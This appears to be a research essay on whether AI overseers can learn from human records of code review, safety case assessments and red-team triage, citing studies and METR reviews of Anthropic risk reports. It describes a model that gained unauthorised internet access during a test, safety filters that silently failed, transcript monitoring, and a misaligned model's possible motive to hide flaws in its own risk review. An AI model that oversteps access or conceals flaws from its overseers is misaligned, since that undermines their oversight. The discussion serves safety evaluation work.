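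Real models don't have to give steps and verdicts equal weight, so the damage may be smaller. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, trained small language models on synthetic school mathematics problems and gave some of the models traces taken from unrelated problems. Within the range of difficulty used in training, these models still answered 81.7% of problems correctly, compared with 100% for a model trained on true traces. But most of their successes were on short problems, and they scored 19.9% against 98.8% on problems with 15 operations, the longest in training. On longer problems they did about as well as a program that always answers zero, while the model trained on true traces still got 58% right at 23 operations.

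That comparison is between true and false traces, so it doesn't show whether false traces are worse than none. But it suggests that a short, easy test could badly overstate how well an overseer has learned from irrelevant reasons.

When Puduppully and colleagues trained a model on traces with about 10% of the text shuffled, it did as well as the one trained on clean traces, even on problems longer than any in training, although none of the traces it generated was valid. At 30%, accuracy on 20-operation problems fell from 83.3% to 43.5%. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) reports that models trained on corrupted or irrelevant traces often matched or beat those trained on correct ones, especially on unfamiliar problems. So a gain from adding traces is not enough to show that a model has learned the expert's reasoning. A useful control would be to train another copy of the model on the same rationales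 attached to the wrong reviews.

### What the theory assumes about the record

The theorems on length assume that the record of steps is complete and accurate, and that the same item always produces the same steps. These assumptions concern imitation. Feedback on steps that a model generates itself, as in reinforcement learning, raises different questions.

Human records violate all three assumptions. A reviewer who ran a search, opened four files and dismissed a worry about rounding may write only "checked callers". They may also misremember which file they opened first. Altabaa and colleagues point out that people make errors when they write out steps by hand, and one of their lower bounds on the number of examples needed increases as the record gets noisier.

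The same reviewer may also reason differently about the same change on another day, so a trace shows only one of the ways the review might have gone. *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel, 2026) shows that the simple comparison no longer holds in this setting, by constructing cases where learning from full traces takes arbitrarily many times more examples than learning a single step to the same accuracy. A learner with full traces still never needs more examples than one with verdicts, since it can ignore the steps. In one natural family of rules, where each step depends on the last $d$ steps and the reasoning runs for $d^2$ steps, the number of examples needed grows roughly with $d$ when the learner sees the traces and with $d^2$ when it doesn't.

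An archive also usually mixes the work of several people. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (Joshi, Magen and colleagues, 2026) studies experts who always agree on the verdict and always reason correctly, but in different ways. It proves that learning from a mixture of their reasoning traces can be computationally infeasible when the traces don't identify the expert, even though a small set from any one expert would be enough. Recording who wrote each trace takes little effort and lets the learner separate them. But that may not help if each expert handles different kinds of cases and the learner can't predict which expert's method suits a new one. These are worst-case results, and ordinary mixtures may be much easier to learn from.

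To get around the problem, they propose that the learner pick a small batch of cases, have one expert write out the steps for all of them, and then pick the next batch based on what it still gets wrong. The number of traces needed from each expert then doesn't grow as the accuracy target gets stricter, although the learner still needs a larger set of plain verdicts. They leave open what happens when some steps are missing from the traces, as they are in nearly every human record.

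### An early experiment with recorded thoughts

Hu and Clune (2023), in *Thought Cloning*, tested the general idea with an agent that had to carry out written instructions in a small simulated world of rooms, doors and coloured objects. The agent could see only the squares in front of it. It learned from a million demonstrations in which each action was paired with a thought, such as "open red door to explore". One part of the agent learned to produce the thoughts, and another learned to use them in choosing actions.

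The agent learned faster than one that copied only the actions, and eventually solved more tasks. Its lead grew as the tasks became longer or more complicated than those in training. A control agent with almost the same design but no training on the thoughts also did worse, so the design alone doesn't explain the gain. But all the agents trained on the same million demonstrations, so the experiment doesn't measure how many demonstrations the thoughts would save.

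An early version of the agent often got stuck during testing, going back and forth between wrong plans. In training it had acted only on correct thoughts, so it had never practised recovering from a bad one. Hu and Clune fixed this by gradually replacing the recorded thoughts with the agent's own during training. An overseer that learns from expert reasoning with the mistakes removed could have the same trouble the first time it pursues a wrong idea.

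The thoughts in this experiment were synthetic. A hand-written program solved each task, and Hu and Clune used fixed rules to translate its internal states into sentences, then added a little random noise. Apart from the noise, the thoughts accurately described what produced the actions, which is close to what the theory assumes. They did not test the method on human thoughts, though they hoped it would eventually learn from videos of people thinking aloud as they work.

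## What code review records

Code review leaves a fuller record than most expert work because it happens in software that saves reviewers' comments and every version of the code. It saves far less of the reading and thinking that lead to an approval. No human reviewer leaves a record as complete as the synthetic thoughts in Hu and Clune's experiment.

### From submission to merge

*Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg et al., 2018) describes the process at Google, using 12 interviews, 44 survey responses and the logs of about 9 million reviewed changes. Suppose the money-transfer change had gone through Critique, Google's internal review tool. The author uploads the change, and Critique stores the old and new code. Automatic checks and tests run, and the results appear beside the code. The reviewer reads the change and may comment on particular lines. The author replies or uploads a revised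 version, and Critique keeps each version, so anyone can later see which edits followed which comment. Once satisfied, the reviewer marks the change "LGTM" ("looks good to me"), and the author merges it into the main codebase. If the change causes trouble, someone may file a bug report, write a fix, or revert the change (undo it with a new one). These later records are separate, and connecting them to the original review can take some work.

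For the money-transfer review, Critique would have kept the change, the test results and the approval, and logged when the reviewer opened the tool, viewed the change and approved it. Sadowski and colleagues used such logs to estimate that developers spend a median of 2.6 hours a week reviewing. These logs could also give a learner some idea of what a reviewer looked at and for how long. But the public datasets that researchers usually train on don't contain them. They mostly pair a piece of changed code with one comment about it.

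### Approvals without comment

Most changes at Google had one reviewer and no comments apart from the approval. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examined 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company and found that about half were approved by a person who wrote nothing.

A silent approval can follow a careful reading or a quick glance. For *Code Review Comprehension*, Wurzel Gonçalves, Rani and colleagues (2025) watched ten experienced reviewers think aloud through 25 reviews from their own work queues. In some reviews, they read until they understood the whole change. In others, they checked only the aspects they knew well, read only part of the change, or settled for a superficial understanding and relied on the tests or on other reviewers. One reviewer said they trust the automated tests when a change is really big. Another approved a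 change because it was "pretty much what I expected to see". A third was willing to accept a solution they did not prefer, because it solved the problem and would not cause trouble later.

These kinds of review could all appear in an archive as the same approval. The study can't show how common each kind is, since it covers only ten people, most of them recommended by others as great reviewers. One participant also said being watched may have made them more thorough than usual.

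Silence about a file is even harder to interpret when a reviewer returns to a change they have seen before. One participant said that in later rounds they ignore any file with no comments. Silence also depends on who wrote the code. Sadowski and colleagues found that developers who had joined Google within the past year typically received more than twice as many comments per change as others. They suggest that reviewers have fewer questions for experienced colleagues. A learner that doesn't know who wrote each change might attribute the difference to the code.

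### Files and conversations outside the record

Participants in Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues' study used many sources besides the code. They mentioned the pull request's title and description in 21 of the 25 reviews, the issue tracker in 11 and the existing discussion in 10. In a fifth of the sessions, they needed to look at other pull requests for context, and in four reviews they tested the change. Some also consulted language documentation, blog posts or ChatGPT. Reviewers might mention these sources in their comments, but they don't have to.

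People also settle concerns in conversation. For *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review* (2013), Bacchelli and Bird observed and interviewed 17 developers at Microsoft and surveyed 873 programmers and 165 managers. Interviewees reported that reviewers who needed to understand a change talked to someone in person 20% to 40% of the time. Much of that talk has probably moved to chat and video calls since then, but it stays out of the review unless someone copies it in. Half of Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues' participants stressed the value of agreeing on an approach with the change's author before the review starts. When that happens, the main objections may never reach the review tool.

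Reviewers who know the code well look up less information. Bacchelli and Bird found that people who own the changed files often skip the description and go straight to the code. Of the programmers surveyed, 91% said that unfamiliar files take longer to review, and one explained that reviewers often have "to read through much more code than that being reviewed". So a learner may sometimes learn more about where to look from a log of a newcomer's reading than from a log of an expert's, even though the expert's verdict is more reliable.

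Known bugs give some idea of how often reviewers need information from outside the change. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examines 1,000 bugs from open-source projects and 800 from two very large private codebases. A language model judged whether each bug was visible in the change itself, and its labels agreed fairly well with people's on a sample. It judged 46.1% of the open-source bugs to be visible, but only 22.8% of those in the private codebases, where the rest required knowing the project, reading other files, or running the code. A learner that sees only the change therefore lacks evidence for most of these bugs.

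### Comments that give no reason

Written comments often omit the reviewer's reasons too. *Explaining Explanations* (Widyasari, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) hand-labelled 793 comments from five of Google's open-source projects.

| What the comment contained | Share |
|---|---|
| A suggestion with no explanation | 42% |
| A suggestion and an explanation | 38% |
| An explanation only | 10% |
| Neither | 10% |

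Just over half of the comments included no reason. One reviewer, for example, asked the code's author to replace "EXPECT" with "ASSERT" and said nothing more. The share without a reason is probably higher in ordinary archives, because the researchers had filtered out comments unlikely to be useful, such as "lgtm, thanks!". They also chose these projects partly because Google tells reviewers in its guidelines to explain their comments.

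However, they labelled only the first comment in each thread, and some reasons come later. In one thread, a reviewer wrote "Let's remove this", the author asked why, and the reviewer replied with a similar example. A dataset of first comments would omit that reply. Bacchelli and Bird cite earlier research at Microsoft by Sutherland and Venolia, which found that review discussions centred on explaining design decisions. Long threads may therefore be the best source of reasons in an archive, but they cover only the points that someone questioned.

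Comments also give a skewed picture of what reviewers are looking for. In Bacchelli and Bird's survey, 44% of programmers ranked finding defects as their top reason for doing reviews. But of the 570 comments the researchers classified, only 14% were about defects, mostly small slips in logic, while 29% were about making the code cleaner or easier to read. Five comments were about security. One senior developer recalled several reviews in which someone had commented on formatting and missed a security problem.

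The sample came from threads with at least two comments, so it leaves out remarks that nobody answered. But Yang and colleagues got a similar figure from open-source projects. After removing comments that were very short, written by bots or rejected by the author, they had 8,639 threads. Only 865 (10%) passed their checks as reports of real bugs. A model that learns to write typical review comments will mostly learn to suggest tidying the code.

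### Training on public comments

Some early systems mostly reused old comments. *Balancing Usefulness and Naturalness* (2026) describes one from 2022, CommentFinder, which looks for past comments that might suit a new change. Other systems train a language model to write new comments, often using a public dataset with 117,739 training pairs. Centellas-Claros and colleagues judged 48% of a sample from this dataset unsuitable for training.

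Their figure is the highest of three, though the studies used different criteria. Centellas-Claros and colleagues report that Tufano and colleagues found 38% of such pairs problematic and that Liu and colleagues found 25%.

Liu and colleagues used a language model to remove bad pairs from the data, but this only partly improved the comments a trained model wrote. One reason is that such filters are inaccurate. Centellas-Claros and colleagues tested twelve combinations of model, instructions and input on two hand-labelled samples. The best combination identified suitable pairs with an F1 of 0.71 on one sample and 0.65 on the other, compared with about 0.54 for random guessing. Showing the filter the code as well as the comment did not generally help. Both models tested, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini, are old, so a current model might do better.

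Another approach is to rewrite the comments. *Harnessing Large Language Models for Curated Code Reviews* (2025) removed irrelevant comments from a large public dataset and had a language model, Llama-3.1-70B, rephrase the rest to be clearer, shorter and more polite. A model trained on the result scored 46% higher on BLEU, which measures how closely the wording of a generated comment matches a reference, and 22% higher on a similar measure for revising code in response to a comment. The BLEU gain is hard to interpret because a model could score higher without finding more bugs. Comments that one model has rephrased are likely to resemble each other, which makes their wording easier to predict.

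Public data also includes comments from reviewers of very different ability. *Leveraging Reviewer Experience in Code Review Comment Generation* (Lin, 2024) proposes using each reviewer's past work on a project as a signal of how good their comments are. That may help a learner copy better reviewers, but experienced reviewers are also the most likely to rely on what they already know.

None of these methods supplies missing evidence or does anything for silent approvals.

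### Checking verdicts against later events

Of the three tasks, code review makes it easiest to check whether a verdict was right. A company can restore the code exactly as the reviewer saw it and run new tests on it, and users will discover many of the bugs the reviewer missed. Developers can also plant bugs in code and train a reviewer to find them. In the other two tasks, someone who accepts a safety argument about a rare accident may never learn whether the argument was sound, and a severity score for a harm that never occurs can't be compared with an outcome.

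Many code-review benchmarks make little use of this advantage. Yang and colleagues point out that most of them, including the recent SWR-Bench, treat human comments as the correct answers, so an AI reviewer can lose marks for reporting a real bug that the human missed. Another recent benchmark, c-CRAB, turns human comments into tests and checks whether a coding agent that follows the AI's review can write code that passes them. The AI reviewer therefore doesn't have to match anyone's wording, but the tests still cover only what the human reviewers noticed.

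Yang and colleagues' benchmark, CRBugBench, uses bugs that people found and fixed. In the open-source part, reviewers caught half of the bugs before the change was merged, and people found the other half afterwards. For the bugs found after merging, the researchers had to work out which change had introduced each one. They started with a standard method called SZZ, which finds the earlier change that last touched the lines a fix deleted or altered, and identifies that change as the source of the bug.

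SZZ makes many mistakes. The last person to touch a line may only have tidied it, and when a fix only adds lines, such as a missing check on the amount, the method has nothing to look up. The researchers had a language model check the 1,168 strongest links, and it rejected 37% of them. After further filtering, they inspected 40 of the bugs in the benchmark by hand and judged 37 valid.

Each bug found after merging was missed by the original review. A model that imitates the archive would learn to approve the changes containing those bugs, but its trainers can correct the labels once the bugs are found. The best AI reviewer in the study, Claude Opus 5, identified 64.2% of these bugs in its top five comments, along with 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught. It averaged 71.9% across the two groups, compared with 47.7% for a model from the same company that was five months older.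 The models did much worse on the private codebases, partly because fewer of the bugs there were visible in the change.

In the open-source projects, the AI reviewers opened the file with the bug in 95.6% of runs and commented on it in 80.2%, but correctly identified the bug in only 56.2%. So they often had the main evidence but failed to infer the bug from it, although some bugs also required knowledge of outside libraries or the wider project. In one case, every model accepted a faulty condition because a code comment and the author's description both stated what the condition was supposed to do.

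### Faults that nobody has found

A lack of later problems is especially weak evidence that code is secure. Users tend to complain about ordinary bugs, but a transfer function that accepts negative amounts works correctly for every honest customer. Rarely used code and recent changes can also look sound only because nobody has run into the fault yet.

Training on later events therefore introduces its own bias. The learner sees many bugs that cause visible failures and very few of the kind an attacker would look for. CRBugBench has the same limitation because it includes only bugs that someone found, fixed and described reasonably well. A reviewer gets no credit for spotting a real security hole that no one had found before. The benchmark also does not measure how often a reviewer objects to sound code. The only limit on such objections is that the reviewer must put the real bug among its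 top few comments.

Reverts are easier to count than bugs, but less informative. A team may revert a change because it clashed with another or because plans changed, and may patch a harmful change instead of reverting it. A revert is a reason to look at the original approval again, but does not by itself show that the reviewer made a mistake.

### What rising volume does to review

A study by He and colleagues followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, each developer was writing about twice as many pull requests, and the company's total had grown to 3.1 times its level in early 2025. The number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull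 requests to handle.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

The share of pull requests with a silent approval stayed at about half, but among those that a person reviewed, the share with no written comment rose from about 56% to about 70%. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their silent approvals roughly doubled.

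Pull requests the company labelled as AI-authored received about 9% more human comments than others by the same author, after adjusting for size. The total number of pull requests also grew so much that the number with a written human comment probably still increased, by roughly two-thirds. The archive therefore gained some human reasoning, but the number of approvals without comments and automated reviews grew much faster.

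Review bots wrote about half of the comments in the archive, and He and colleagues had to separate these from the human ones using account names, repeated phrasing and some manual checking. A learner trained on the unfiltered archive would partly be imitating earlier AI reviewers, including their mistakes.

It is hard to tell whether the thinner human review let more bugs through. The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly, and pull request authors were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that these measures miss defects, incidents and code that is becoming harder to maintain. The share of reverts can also fall because the number of pull requests is growing. The company was unusually keen on AI and put no limits on its developers' use of it,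 so review may have changed more slowly elsewhere.

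## What safety case assessments record

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Some of a code reviewer's mistakes eventually show up as bugs, but people who assess safety cases are often judging whether something will happen that has never happened, such as an accident in a new type of reactor. They write far more than code reviewers, sometimes hundreds of pages for one decision, so their archives might seem much better material for training an overseer.

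### Claims, arguments and evidence

Suppose the payments company has to convince its bank that nobody can use the transfer function to steal money. Its main claim might be that the function never moves a negative amount. The argument is that every caller checks the amount first, and the evidence is a list of callers with a test result for each. A large safety case breaks the main claim into sub-claims, and breaks those down again until each is narrow enough for a test or calculation to support.

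Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers its Claude models, has a section on misalignment built in this way. Misalignment is the danger that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The section makes eight numbered claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Another claim, that severe and pervasive unknown misalignment is very unlikely, has four sub-claims. These draw on experience with earlier models, experiments with adversarially designed training, how Anthropic trained the current models, and an assessment of the models' alignment.

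An assessor checks each inference by asking whether the claim could be false even if all the evidence for it were true. Much of this work is a search for defeaters, which are facts that would cast doubt on a claim. *Eliminative Argumentation* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2015) sorts defeaters by what they attack. A rebutting defeater attacks the claim itself, as when a test transfer of −£50 goes through. An undermining defeater attacks the evidence, as when the list of callers is a year old. An undercutting defeater attacks the inference. For example, every caller may check the amount, but another program could alter it between the check and the transfer.

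Assessors can rarely rule out every defeater, so they have to decide whether the remaining doubt is acceptable. British safety regulators ask whether the operator has made the risk as low as reasonably practicable, which means the operator may leave out a further precaution only if its cost would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. Two assessors with identical lists of doubts can reach different decisions, and a reader couldn't tell why from the lists.

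### Reactors and medicines

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation publishes long assessment reports on new reactor designs, with a separate report for each technical subject. Its assessors examine only a sample of the company's case, and they state in the report what they sampled, which principles they applied and what the future operator still has to resolve.

A dispute over the EPR, a French-designed reactor, shows how much of this reasoning can become public. The EPR had one set of computers to run the plant and another to keep it safe if something went wrong, and the safety argument depended on the two being independent. In 2009, the British, French and Finnish regulators jointly objected that the systems were too heavily interconnected. Their objection was an undercutting defeater, because the argument could fail even if each system was reliable. Suppose, with hypothetical figures,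 that each system failed once in 10,000 demands. If the failures were independent, both systems would fail together once in 100 million demands. But if 1% of failures in the first system also disabled the second, both would fail about once in a million. For the British version, the designers added a backup safety system that does not use computers.

A learner could follow that dispute from objection to design change, but could not check most of the engineering because much of the supporting analysis is confidential. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission generally publishes its written questions to applicants and their answers, with proprietary details removed. These questions are probably the closest thing in any public archive to a list of the defeaters an assessor considered.

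The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is unusually open about disagreement. When it approves a drug with a new active ingredient, the law requires it to publish a summary review that notes any disagreements within the review team and how the team resolved them. In 2021, the FDA approved aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease that had succeeded in one large trial and failed in another. The published file includes a statistical review that found the evidence of benefit insufficient and a more favourable clinical assessment. It also includes memos from senior officials, who approved the drug because it reduced amyloid plaques in the brain and they thought the reduction was reasonably likely to predict a benefit. Files like this are valuable for training because they show experts reasoning from the same evidence to different conclusions. However, the published files leave out the data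 for each patient, which FDA reviewers can use to rerun a company's analyses.

The drug archive also contained very few refusals until 2025, when the FDA began routinely publishing the letters in which it declines to approve a drug. Before then, companies could describe the letters they received, but Lurie and colleagues (2015) compared 61 letters with the companies' press releases and found that the releases mentioned only 93 of the FDA's 687 statements about what was wrong. A learner that relied on the public files would therefore have seen many weaknesses that the FDA accepted but few that it didn't.

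### METR's review of Anthropic's misalignment case

Outside reviews of AI developers' safety arguments are much more recent. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) argued that the company's deployed models posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of contributing to a catastrophe through misaligned actions. Anthropic released the report with an internal review and an independent one by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR saw redacted and unredacted drafts while preparing its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), and both organisations revised their documents during the process. An objection that Anthropic addressed in a draft might therefore not appear in either final text.

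Anthropic's August 2026 report rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that conclusion for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that it was correct for the models Anthropic had in July, mainly because those models had limited capabilities. They gave less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

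The reasons matter more here than the verdict. If the next model has the same safeguards but is much more capable, the main reason for calling the risk low no longer holds. A learner that saw only the verdict, or attributed it to the safeguards, might approve the next model too.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight, and it drew only on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led the reviewers to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, but it did neither. The public can therefore read the whole review and learn how the examples affected the reviewers' judgment, but can't see the examples. A model trained on the review could learn to repeat its conclusion about Anthropic, but not how to judge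 another company's monitoring from similar examples.

METR's earlier work on the same company has a similar pattern. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automating research and development. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* accepted that conclusion but found that Anthropic had not adequately supported it, and noted the company's heavy reliance on non-public evidence. METR also found faults in a survey of Anthropic's staff. In May, METR (2026) released both the original review and an updated one, with an appendix on how they differ. Two versions of a judgment are more useful to a learner than one, because the differences show how the assessors responded to new information.

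### Evidence that Anthropic redacted

METR had much more access for its next project. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

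METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they concealed.

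A learner given only the public text would have the conclusions, some of the reasons, and short descriptions of evidence it can't examine. More reports with the same gaps would not supply that evidence. The learner would also lack some of the reasoning steps. METR explains that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to interpret it. So even someone with the full file might not be able to tell how METR weighed the pieces of evidence against each other.

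On the same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low. But METR thought these models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. METR had seen a private version of the risk report and extensive other data.

In the reviews it published in May, October and November, METR accepted the developer's overall conclusion but was more critical than the developer of part of the case for it. A model trained on these reviews could learn to imitate them fairly well by agreeing with whatever a company concludes and adding some doubts about its evidence. It would sound like a careful assessor even when reviewing a company whose models were dangerous.

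Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that outsiders can form their own views and tell which evaluators are competent. She accepts that trade secrets and limited staff time make complete openness impossible. Cotra, who works on METR's investigations, cites its report on an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The investigators described their methods but did not share their prompts or code. She thinks a careful reader can still interpret the findings about as well as she can. If that's right, the report is a much better demonstration to learn from than one that omits the best evidence.

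Cotra also argues that AI companies' current claims about safety are too vague to verify or disprove. Anthropic's numbered claims are easier to examine than a general assurance, but several depend on words such as "unlikely" and "low". An assessor has to decide how much doubt those words allow, and two reviews could use them differently without anyone noticing.

The five questions from the money-transfer review show where each kind of public record is weakest.

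| Question | Reactor designs | New drugs | AI risk reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the assessor examine? | A stated sample, including confidential documents | Trial data, published mostly as summaries | Kinds of evidence, with important examples withheld |
| Which alternatives did they consider? | Major objections | Disagreements among reviewers | Some objections, but few of those settled in drafts |
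| Why did the verdict follow? | Detailed reasons for each subject | Detailed reasons from each discipline | Main reasons, but not the weight of hidden evidence |
| How sure were they? | Mostly a list of unresolved matters | Statistical uncertainty and dissent | Phrases such as "best guess" |
| Was the verdict right? | Rarely known | Partly known, often years later | Rarely known, apart from some incidents |

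Drug reviews are the best overall. In AI risk reviews, assessors often say openly what they doubted and what they could not publish, but this doesn't replace the evidence.

### A full file without an assessment

A company can also produce all the documents of a safety case without doing the thinking they describe. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. The most likely cause was fuel reaching a hot-air duct. BAE Systems, which was responsible for the design, had handed over a safety case for the fleet in 2004.

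*The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's report of the official inquiry, found that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", yet gave its customer the impression that the work was complete. The fire hazard from the duct was among those it had not properly assessed. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported the sign-off without reading BAE Systems' reports. The Ministry of Defence's project team later classified the duct hazard as tolerable.

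The safety case also rated fuel leaks as "improbable", which meant they might affect one or two aircraft in the life of the fleet. The Air Force's board of inquiry found an average of about 40 leaks a year in the fault records.

A learner trained on this file would have found a list of hazards, written reasons for the ratings and support from QinetiQ, the independent adviser. QinetiQ had not read the reports before giving its support, but the file would have looked the same if it had. Haddon-Cave found this out by interviewing the people involved and obtaining their emails and working papers.

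Still, an AI assessor might have done better than the human one. It would at least have read every page, and it should have treated the number of open hazards as a warning. To catch the error about fuel leaks, it would also have needed the fault records and a reason to look at them. It could learn to make these checks from assessors who do the work properly, but a model trained to copy QinetiQ's verdict would learn to sign off on safety cases like this one.

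Haddon-Cave recommended much shorter safety cases, written in-house and easy to understand. This is a reason not to judge a training archive by its length, since the writers may have put the least thought into some of the longest documents.

### Few cases and late evidence of error

Between 2012 and 2022, British regulators completed assessments of four new reactor designs and approved all four. In four reviews of Anthropic's risk reports in 2026, METR accepted every overall conclusion that the risk was low or very low. A learner that always approves would match all eight verdicts. The earlier example with 1,024 possible review rules needed up to 993 verdicts from an expert, and these archives contain far fewer. The FDA's archive is larger because it approves dozens of new drugs a year, but each case still records only one decision for a very long file.

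Splitting each assessment into judgments about individual inferences would give more examples, perhaps hundreds from a single reactor report. But these would all come from the same team looking at the same design, so one mistaken assumption could affect most of them. A learner would learn less from them than from the same number of judgments from separate cases.

Many of the verdicts can't be corrected from outcomes either. Suppose an assessor accepts that a plant will have a serious accident once in 10,000 years, when the true rate is once in 1,000. The plant would have a 97% chance of running for 30 years without one, compared with 99.7% at the claimed rate. Thirty years without a serious accident would therefore barely help to distinguish a good assessment from one that was wrong by a factor of ten.

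Drugs provide more evidence because many people take them. Downing and colleagues (2017) followed 222 new drugs that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. For 71 of them (32%), a safety problem later led to a withdrawal, a prominent new warning or a public safety notice. The median time from approval to the first such event was 4.2 years. Many of these approvals were probably still right, since a drug can be worth taking despite a serious side effect discovered later.

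In AI, too, evidence can come to light long after the event. In a March 2026 review of Anthropic's sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low, but said it would have been less confident without several weeks of public use free of major incidents. In August, Anthropic discovered that an early version of the same model had gained unauthorised access to a real outside system in January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the model was taking a cybersecurity test and had been told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. The incident shows that a company can take seven months to notice a problem, so "no known incidents" is weaker evidence than it sounds. It doesn't show that METR's verdict was wrong, because it happened in a test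 and not in public use.

Safeguards can also fail unnoticed. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a disclosure in the August risk report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to stop Claude from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not run on contractors' conversations. A safety argument from that period that assumed the filters covered all conversations would have had an undermining defeater its assessors did not know about.

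The written reasons are also biased. Regulators write their final reports after reaching a decision, and knowing that companies, courts or campaigners may challenge it encourages them to present the reasons that are easiest to defend and leave out the false starts. A developer's risk report is also an argument for the developer's conclusion. The reasons given can be true and still not be the ones that persuaded the assessor, or they may appear in a different order. A learner that treats them as a reasoning trace could learn to justify approvals without learning how to decide whether to approve.

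### Language models as assessors

Language models can already do parts of this work without training on such archives. In *CoDefeater*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2024) asked models to find defeaters in safety arguments for two systems. The models found some that experts had identified, as well as plausible new ones.

In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) turned established criteria for reviewing safety cases into formal rules and included them in the instructions for four models. DeepSeek-R1 performed best, ahead of GPT-4.1. They concluded that people still needed to refine the models' reviews. All four models are now well out of date, so current ones may do considerably better.

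Tests of this kind mainly measure how well a model criticises an argument from its text alone. A good critic could notice that the Nimrod safety case gave little support for its rating of fuel leaks, but would need the fault records to discover that there were about 40 leaks a year.

Developers have also begun to use models to review their own safety cases. Anthropic included a section called "Claude's review of this risk assessment" in its August 2026 report. Claude's objections may be useful, but the review is a poor test of its skill as an assessor because nobody has a list of the report's real flaws to compare it with. A misaligned model might also have reason to hide a flaw in the report, which is about the danger that Claude models are misaligned.

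Anthropic's search for the cybersecurity incidents comes closer to a test. The company first used an AI agent to search roughly 141,000 transcripts of its models' work, and identified three incidents. The search missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access, including the one with the January incident. Anthropic then ran a wider scan of about 481 million transcripts. A first stage flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The scan found all four known incidents again and no others as severe. However, four is a small number, and Anthropic already knew what these incidents looked like when it ran the scan.

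Researchers could build a larger test by planting defeaters in sound safety cases, much as developers plant bugs in code. They might change a failure rate, remove a caller from a list or swap in a test result from an older version of the system. They would then know the flaw in each case without waiting for an accident to reveal it. But the test would include only flaws that somebody had already thought of.

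## What red-team triage records

Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail so that its owners can fix weaknesses before anyone exploits them. Red teamers may be employees, contractors or outsiders hoping for a reward, known as a bug bounty. When they report a failure, someone has to triage it by deciding whether it is real, reproducible and new, how severe it is, and who must act.

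Red-team triage decisions far outnumber safety case assessments, and each starts from a concrete failure. Software companies have triaged reports of security flaws for decades, so researchers know much more about their triage than about the newer kind at AI companies.

### From report to closing code

Suppose the payments company adds an AI assistant to its app, and a tester reports that the assistant revealed another customer's balance. The report, which includes a description and a transcript of the conversation, opens a ticket. A triager reruns the conversation, looks for earlier reports of the same problem, rates the severity as "high" and assigns the ticket to the team that maintains the assistant. Once the team has dealt with the ticket, someone changes its status to "closed" and picks a closing code.

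Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *From Reviewers' Lens*, collected 9,942 public tickets from HackerOne, a platform that runs bug bounty programmes for many organisations. The tickets have similar fields, plus a timeline of comments and the reporter's reputation score. The closing codes on such tickets are less informative than they look.

| Closing code | Usual meaning | What a learner still doesn't know |
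|---|---|---|
| Resolved | The flaw was real and the team fixed it | How close the decision was |
| Informative | The report is useful but needs no security action | Whether the flaw is harmless, out of scope or an accepted trade-off |
| Not applicable | The report shows no valid, reproducible problem | How hard the triager tried to reproduce it |
| Duplicate | Someone had already reported the problem | Whether the first report was valid |
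| Won't fix | The team chose to leave things as they are | Whether the flaw is minor or just expensive to fix |

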